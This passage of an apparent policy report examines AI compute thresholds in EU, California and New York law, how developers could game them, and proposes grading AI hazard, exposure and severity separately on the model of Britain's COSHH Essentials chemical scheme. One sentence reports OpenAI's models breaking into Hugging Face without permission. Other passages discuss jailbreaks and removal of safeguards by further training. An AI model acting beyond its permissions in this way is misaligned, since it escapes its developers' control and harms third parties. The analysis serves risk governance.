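| Write 1 trillion tokens with it | 2 × 500 billion × 1 trillion = 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes, unless the text is public |
| Train the small model | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Total for the small model | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | 27% below the EU threshold |

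The exemption in the first row comes from the European Commission's guidelines, which let developers leave out the training of a "parent" model used in distillation. If the large model's training counted, the total would be about 1.3 × 10²⁶, nearly 13 times the threshold.

Suppose the small model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks with a million tokens per attempt, and the large one solves 45%. If each doubling of the tokens adds five percentage points, a steady gain like the one AISI saw in its cybersecurity tests, the small model reaches 45% with 32 million tokens. Each such attempt takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of what its training took, and none of those operations count towards the threshold. The small model can therefore match the large one's million-token score on these tasks while remaining below the threshold.

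The success rates are invented, but capable models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations do exist. According to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report, its V3 model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out at 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek found the model comparable to leading American ones.

The Act partly addresses this, because a model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the class even if it took little computing to train. But only the computing thresholds currently trigger the duty to notify, so the Commission would have to learn about such a model some other way, for instance from its panel of scientists. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed the problem more directly. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million,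 but the final definition relies on the 10²⁶ figure.

### What is known about gaming

DeepSeek-V3 was well below the EU threshold, but that is not evidence that its developer was trying to avoid the law. American limits on chip exports to China and the wish to save money better explain its small computing budget. Showing that a developer deliberately stayed below a threshold would require its internal plans or a pattern across many models, like the bunching that Ozaltun and colleagues found in air-pollution permits. Notifications to the Commission can't reveal such a pattern, because only developers above the threshold have to send them.

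Most of the concern about gaming is therefore based on prediction. Experts in the Oxford survey agreed (1.20) that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The Commission's guidelines make some kinds of gaming harder. A developer can't split training into stages and count each separately, because all the stages belong to the same model. Seveso's addition rule similarly stops a site from staying below the thresholds by dividing its stock among many substances.

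The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model, with its own duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most modifications will not reach.

For example, one company might train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold. A second company could then add 2.5 × 10²⁴, or 28% of the original. The modified model has taken 1.15 × 10²⁵ operations in total, which is above the threshold. But the first company's model is below it, and the second company added less than the one third needed to become a provider. That figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still step in if the change was significant. The Commission also expects few modifications to reach a third, so this gap is theoretical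 for now.

The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

Attempts to change the threshold itself are better documented. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, which would free companies from duties without any change to their models. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also supported an update, so the case for one doesn't depend on that motive. A higher threshold would exclude some models that are no longer advanced, but it would also exclude more distilled models unless the Commission added a capability test at the same time.

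The main dispute under SB 53 so far has been over the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke both the framework and the law by leaving out a protection when it released its first model with a High cybersecurity rating. OpenAI read the framework differently. The allegation doesn't establish a violation, but it shows how SB 53 turns an ambiguous phrase in a company's own policy into a legal question.

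This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since a precise promise is easier to break. It also gives them a reason to revise a threshold before a model reaches it. SB 53 allows such revisions without the state's approval, but a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

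## Grading hazard and exposure separately: from workplace chemicals to AI

Since 1998, small British firms have graded a chemical's hazard and exposure separately and then combined the two. That year the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, introduced a scheme for this called COSHH (Control of Substances Hazardous to Health) Essentials. The AI laws in Europe, California and New York don't grade models this way.

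The scheme is for employers without access to a specialist. *Margins of Safety Provided by COSHH Essentials* (Jones and Nicas, 2006) cites a survey of 1,000 British workplaces that regularly used chemicals. Only half of the employers' representatives understood the term "occupational exposure limit", the highest concentration of a substance that workers should breathe. *An Assessment of the Robustness of the COSHH-Essentials* (Vaughan and Rajan-Sithamparanadarajah, 2017) reports that more than 95% of substances have no such limit.

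### From the label to a control

The user first assigns the substance to one of five hazard groups, using the GHS warnings on the label. HSE's *COSHH essentials*, the regulator's technical guide to the scheme, gives the highest concentration in air that counts as adequate control for each group.

| Hazard group | Examples of label warnings | Dust (mg per cubic metre) | Vapour (parts per million) |
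|---|---|---|---|
| A | Causes skin irritation | 10 | 500 |
| B | Harmful if swallowed | 1 | 50 |
| C | Toxic if swallowed; causes severe burns | 0.1 | 5 |
| D | Fatal if swallowed; suspected of causing cancer | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| E | May cause cancer; may cause asthma if inhaled | No level set | No level set |

The groups combine potency with severity, since irritation belongs in group A and most cancer warnings in group E. They also reflect the strength of the evidence, because a suspected carcinogen is one group below a known one. So although COSHH Essentials separates exposure from hazard, it doesn't grade severity separately.

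Next, the user estimates exposure from the amount of the substance in use and how easily it gets into the air. The amount may be grams, kilograms or tonnes of a solid, or the equivalent volumes of a liquid. How easily a solid gets into the air depends on whether it comes as pellets, granules or fine powder. For a liquid, it depends on how readily the liquid evaporates at the working temperature. These two factors together put the job in one of four exposure bands.

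The firm then looks up the control in a table. The mildest is good general ventilation. The next is an engineering control such as an extraction hood, which HSE expects to cut the concentration tenfold. The third is full containment, which should cut it a hundredfold. If that is not enough, the firm must get specialist advice.

### One powder in two workshops

Suppose two workshops use the same crystalline solid, labelled "Harmful if swallowed". It belongs in Group B, so the air should contain no more than 1 mg of dust per cubic metre. One workshop weighs out a few grams at a time, and the other tips tonnes of it into a mixer. HSE predicts these dust levels, in mg per cubic metre:

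| Control | Workshop using grams | Workshop using tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| General ventilation | 0.01 to 0.1 | Above 10 |
| Extraction | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 to 10 |
| Containment | Below 0.001 | 0.1 to 1 |

The first workshop needs only ventilation, while the second has to enclose the process. If the second workshop bought the substance as pellets that don't break up, the substance would still be in Group B, but the predicted level with ventilation alone would fall to between 0.1 and 1, and the workshop wouldn't need the enclosure.

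The scheme works because both scales use the same unit, the concentration in air, and move in tenfold steps. A substance one hazard group higher must be kept to a tenth of the concentration, so the same job usually needs one more level of control. AI has no equivalent unit that could measure both a model's hacking ability and its number of users.

For Group E substances, the hazard group alone determines the duty. Even a few grams require specialist advice, because nobody can confidently identify a level of exposure that carries no significant risk.

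### What air samples showed

HSE was confident that its advice would lead to adequate control "in the vast majority of situations". Researchers tested this by comparing the scheme's predictions with measurements from real workplaces.

*History and Evolution of Control Banding* (Zalk and Nelson, 2008) describes the first large test, in which Tischer and colleagues at Germany's occupational-safety institute compared the predictions with 958 measurements in 2003. The results were encouraging, and most measurements fell within the predicted ranges. The main exceptions were solvents and glues that workers spread over large surfaces, and powders that they handled by the kilogram under extraction. There, between 5% and 22% of solvent samples and 5% to 7% of powder samples were above the predicted range. The data contained very little on jobs involving millilitres or tonnes, so the results apply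 mainly to medium-sized jobs.

Three years later, an American test gave much worse results. *Evaluation of COSHH Essentials for Vapor Degreasing and Bag Filling Operations* (Jones and Nicas, 2006) used air samples that government investigators collected between 1981 and 2002. The samples came from 34 plants that cleaned metal parts in hot solvent vapour and 22 that filled bags with powder. Where some control was present, 78% of the solvent samples and 48% of the powder samples exceeded the scheme's limit.

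Those figures overstate the scheme's failure, because many plants had weaker controls than it would have required. Among solvent samples from plants with the right type of control, 34 of 62, or 55%, still exceeded the limit. Most of these came from plants using extraction, where 30 of 38 samples were over the limit, compared with 4 of 24 under containment. Of the 13 solvent plants known to have extraction, only two had an acceptable airflow. An extraction hood that should cut exposure tenfold may reduce it far less if nobody maintains the hood.

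The scheme also sometimes called for more equipment than was needed. It would have done so in solvent plants without extraction or containment, where 61% of samples were already within the limit. The plants were not a random sample, and unions had requested many of the investigations, so these percentages may not hold for industry in general. But Jones and Nicas were right to conclude that firms should measure the air after installing a control.

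Zalk and Nelson recount a dispute over the cost of measuring exposure. Kromhout, a critic of the scheme, pointed out that exposure during an eight-hour shift can vary by a factor of between 3 and 4,000, and he thought it a false economy to install controls without measuring. Topping, who defended the scheme, replied that the measurements Kromhout wanted would be impossibly expensive and that Britain didn't have the capacity to make them. In a telephone survey of 500 chemical purchasers who had used the scheme, 75% had acted to control exposure. That is a benefit if they would otherwise have done nothing, but it doesn't show that the controls worked.

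### Where the margin of safety ran out

A workshop that meets the scheme's limits can still be unsafe if the limits are too high. Jones and Nicas checked the limits by dividing the lowest dose that harms animals in each hazard group by the highest concentration the scheme allows in a workplace. A ratio of 100 means workers breathe at most a hundredth of the dose that harms animals. The ratio was always above 100 for dusts, but it was below 1 for some vapours in Group C, which means the scheme allowed workers to breathe more than the lowest dose that harms animals.

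Under the European rules of the time, Group C included vapours that damaged rats' health at concentrations as low as 25 mg per cubic metre, breathed six hours a day for 90 days. Spread over an eight-hour shift, that is about 19 mg per cubic metre. The scheme allows 5 parts per million of a Group C vapour, which is about 31 mg per cubic metre for a solvent with a molecular weight of 150. The ratio of the harmful concentration to the allowed one is 19 ÷ 31 = 0.6, so a worker in a workshop that fully complied could breathe more than the dose that harmed the rats.

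HSE's designers had aligned the limits for dust and vapour to keep the scheme simple. But dust limits are in units of weight and vapour limits are in parts per million, and the same number of parts per million weighs more if the molecules are heavier. The GHS cut-offs for this kind of harm are stricter, so using them in the same calculation gives a ratio of about 5, which is still small. For the general public, the US Environmental Protection Agency's method would put a factor of 10,000 between such an animal dose and a safe level.

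Vaughan and Rajan-Sithamparanadarajah later compared the scheme's ranges with official exposure limits for 850 substances and found that the ranges were still valid. Jones and Nicas had already questioned this kind of check, because official limits partly reflect what industry can achieve. The scheme is about as protective as ordinary workplace limits, but those limits sometimes leave little margin of safety.

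### Splitting AI risk into parts

The idea of dividing AI risk into components is several years old. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the formula

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability,

where vulnerability is how susceptible people or systems are to damage. They illustrate it with a chemical plant. Less dangerous chemicals reduce the hazard, a site far from towns reduces exposure, and protective clothing reduces vulnerability. For AI, they argue that research on alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend) reduces the hazard, that monitoring reduces exposure, and that making systems robust against attack reduces vulnerability.

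Vulnerability is a useful addition because a hacking model is less dangerous to a hospital that patches its software promptly, just as a pesticide kills fewer patients where doctors can treat the poisoning. However, Hendrycks and Mazeika include severity in "hazard", and they use the multiplication sign only to show that the factors interact. They also propose dividing by people's ability to cope, which makes the risk infinite if that ability is zero. A company can therefore use the formula as a checklist, but not to rank two disasters from which nobody could recover.

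The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into risk categories, and Novelli and colleagues call the boundaries between them risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues disagree with the term, because the Act does not define the categories by the likelihood and severity of harm.

Raman and colleagues at Berkeley go further towards actual scales. They recommend grading severity in steps such as 0–10 deaths, then 11–100, with similar scales for property damage and economic disruption. They also want developers to set some thresholds without counting safeguards, because users can get around most safeguards with jailbreaks or remove them by further training. For a model whose weights anyone will be able to download, they suggest a stricter capability threshold, perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert. This accounts for exposure by moving the hazard threshold, which is simpler than adding a second scale.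 But a reader who sees only that a model crossed its threshold can't tell whether it was unusually capable or unusually accessible.

Other researchers estimate risk directly. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from each success. Suppose that 20 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected damage is 20 × 5 × 0.02 × $10 million = $20 million. If an AI model raised the success rate to 6% and drew in 20 more groups, the expected damage would be 40 × 5 × 0.06 × $10 million = $120 million. The model's capability triples the success rate, and access to the model doubles the number of groups.

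Experts translate test scores into probabilities for the calculation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an earlier study by Murray in which cybersecurity experts saw the hardest tasks a model could solve, then estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a given step of an attack. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a range instead of a single number and run thousands of random combinations of these estimates to see how uncertain the total is. Righetti has made similar estimates for biology, such as how much more likely a deliberate epidemic would become if AI enabled more science undergraduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza.

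These models show which assumption matters most, which may be more useful than the final figure. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm from AI to check the models against. They tested the method mainly on cyberattacks and don't claim that it works for gradual harms such as job losses. Because few people are expert in both AI and a particular danger, the researchers also experiment with using language models as estimators, which adds another source of error.

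### One model, released four ways

To see what separate grades would add, imagine a model that can break into a typical hospital's network when an unskilled person asks it to. Testers find this capability with the safeguards turned off and give it a hazard grade of 3 out of 4. Suppose 5,000 people in the world want to attack a hospital but can't without help.

The exposure grade depends on how many of these people would get help from the model. Grade 1 means fewer than one person on average, grade 2 means 1 to 9, grade 3 means 10 to 99, grade 4 means 100 to 999, and grade 5 means 1,000 or more. The severity grade depends on how many people would die in the worst plausible series of attacks before somebody stopped it. Raman and colleagues suggest the steps used here, which are up to 10 deaths for grade 1, 11 to 100 for grade 2, and 101 to 1,000 for grade 3.

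| Deployment | Would-be attackers who get help | Hazard | Exposure | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Vetted users | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Public, with safeguards | 50 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Downloadable weights | 5,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Inside the company, there is a one-in-ten chance that a staff member is a would-be attacker. The severity grade is fairly high because staff can run thousands of copies at once, so attacks could reach many hospitals before anyone noticed. Among outside users, one attacker gets through vetting, but each account has a spending limit and the company can close it. In the public version, all 5,000 would-be attackers can sign up, and the safeguards stop 99% of them. Nobody can stop attackers who download the weights, and their attacks could continue until hospitals had repaired their systems.

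A single capability grade would be 3 in every row. It would hide a hundredfold difference between the public service and the downloadable weights, and a far larger one between internal use and the weights. Astra's Critical rating has the same limitation because it covers both the version for approved defenders and the much more restricted default.

A single risk grade would also hide which precautions are needed. The exposure and severity scales both rise in roughly tenfold steps, so adding the two grades gives a rough measure of total risk. Internal use and vetted access both total 3, but for internal use the company should limit how many copies its staff can run unsupervised, while for vetted access it should check outside applicants more carefully.

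The table simplifies in two important ways. First, it counts only people who misuse the model, although a model can also act without permission, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. For that danger, exposure would have to count the systems a model can reach, and internal use might get the worst grade. Second, the table treats the hazard grade as fixed. Raman and colleagues point out that people with the weights can train a model further to add abilities, so testers should grade downloadable models after trying such training themselves.

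### The objections

Exposure can change suddenly. The 99% figure for the public version holds only if no reliable jailbreak is circulating. If one appears online and the company takes a week to block it, all 5,000 would-be attackers can get help during that week, and the exposure grade rises from 3 to 5. The company may not know that this has happened, whereas a workshop owner who moves from grams to tonnes does.

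Theft could matter even more. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody steals the internal model's weights and publishes them. This adds an average of 50 attackers (1% of 5,000), which is as many as the public version has and 500 times the figure in the table. The average is misleading, because the number is close to zero in most years and 5,000 in a year when the weights are published. A low exposure grade for an unreleased model is therefore largely a judgement about the company's security. The company can't reverse the publication of its weights. As Raman and colleagues note, a company can quickly withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not one that people have downloaded.

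Severity is hard to grade because few of the worst events have happened, so researchers have to rely on expert estimates. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were over five years, with and without extra efforts to reduce the risks. The levels ranged from negligible to catastrophic across ten areas, including physical injury and privacy. A large panel is better than a single company's guess, but its estimates are still opinions, and experts who read the same few papers may make the same mistakes. The grade can also depend on where the harm occurs. Raman and colleagues observe that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poor one.

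Even good grades can mislead if people combine them badly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a company that multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and how hard the hazard is to observe. The product ranges from 1 to 64, which would fit three scores from 1 to 4. Cox warned in 2008 that multiplying ranked scores can put risks in the wrong order.

Suppose a likelihood score of 1 means a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, and each further point makes the event ten times as likely. Suppose also that a severity score of 1 means 10 deaths, and each further point multiplies the deaths by 100. The two hazards below are equally hard to observe, so the third score doesn't affect their order.

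| | Likelihood | Severity | Scores multiplied | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard X | 3 (10%) | 2 (1,000 deaths) | 6 | 100 |
| Hazard Y | 1 (0.1%) | 4 (10 million deaths) | 4 | 10,000 |

X gets the higher score, although Y would kill 100 times as many people on average. The error comes from multiplying ranks. Multiplying actual numbers and probabilities, as Murray and colleagues do, is legitimate. A company can add ranks instead if equal steps represent equal ratios, as they do in COSHH Essentials. Here, a point of severity represents a factor of 100, so it should count double. X then gets 3 + 4 = 7 and Y gets 1 + 8 = 9, which puts them in the right order. A simpler solution is to publish the grades side by side without combining them.

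Finally, using three scales gives companies and regulators more to disagree about. Reviewers disagreed even about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a single threshold, the one for AI research. An exposure grade would add disputes about how many attackers a filter stops, and the company that built the filter would have most of the evidence. Zalk and Nelson report that one designer of HSE's scheme limited the number of factors so that non-experts could use it. Complexity is a smaller problem for AI companies, which employ experts, than for outsiders trying to check the result.

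### What separate grades make possible

If a model gets only one grade, a company that wants credit for better safeguards has to argue that the model is less dangerous or that the duties attached to its grade should not apply. With separate grades, the company can accept hazard grade 3 and show that new filters have lowered exposure from grade 4 to grade 3. This removes one motive for running weak tests or rewriting the definition of hazard grade 3.

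The company would still have to show that its safeguards work. At the American solvent plants, over half of the samples were too high even with the right type of control. An AI company should therefore get a lower exposure grade only if tests show that its safeguards work when people try to defeat them, and it should lose that grade if later monitoring shows that the safeguards have stopped working.

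A separate exposure grade also gives a company a clear reason to reassess a model when access changes. Offering the model to the public, connecting it to new tools or removing a spending limit can make harm much more likely without any new training. An assessment of capability alone would stay the same even if the company published the weights. With an exposure grade, each of these steps requires a new assessment, just as a workshop has to consult HSE's table again when it starts using a chemical by the tonne.

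Separate grades would also make disagreements easier to resolve, even if there were more of them. Two reviewers who agree that a model is "high risk" may have different reasons. If one grades its exposure 2 and the other 4, they can look for evidence on how many people get past the safeguards. If they disagree about severity, they need different evidence, such as how quickly hospitals can restore their systems.

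These advantages seem to outweigh the extra complexity, as long as a low exposure grade can't cancel a high hazard grade. That condition is needed mainly because models can be stolen. Without the condition, a company might neglect the security of a dangerous model because few people use it, even though only that security keeps the number of users low.

### Letting exposure and severity only add duties

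One way to meet that condition is to let the hazard grade set minimum duties, which exposure and severity can only add to. HSE already sets such a minimum for Group E, where a firm needs specialist advice for any amount of a substance. HSE's reason is that nobody can confidently identify a safe level of exposure to these substances, and the same is true of the most dangerous AI capabilities.

For the imaginary hospital-hacking model, the minimum might include strong protection of the weights, monitoring of all use, including by staff, and a tested way to shut the model down. The other grades would then add duties:

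| Deployment | Added because of exposure | Added because of severity |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | None | A limit on how many copies can run unsupervised |
| Vetted users | Identity checks and a stated purpose | None |
| Public, with safeguards | Filters on requests and answers, and regular outside attempts to defeat them | None |

The table leaves out downloadable weights because a company can't both protect the weights and publish them. The minimum alone would rule out publishing the weights of any model at grade 3. The boundary of grade 3 is therefore very important, since a model just below it could still be released to everyone. Regulators would need strong evidence before setting the boundary low, because outside researchers and small firms also use downloadable models for legitimate work.

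The rule would sometimes be too strict. Three researchers studying the model on a computer with no network connection would have the same minimum duties as a company with a thousand staff. COSHH Essentials avoids some of this excess by letting low exposure reduce the control for Groups A to D. It also allows a step down, from containment to extraction or from extraction to ventilation, for jobs under 15 minutes a day. An AI scheme could do the same at its lower hazard grades, where a mistake would cause limited and repairable harm, and keep a fixed minimum only at the top.

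A fixed minimum would also give companies a reason to argue that a model is just below the top grades. Separate grades can't prevent that, but a company that won the argument would still have duties based on exposure and severity. A model just below the line would therefore not escape regulation the way 19.5% ammonia escapes the US federal programme.
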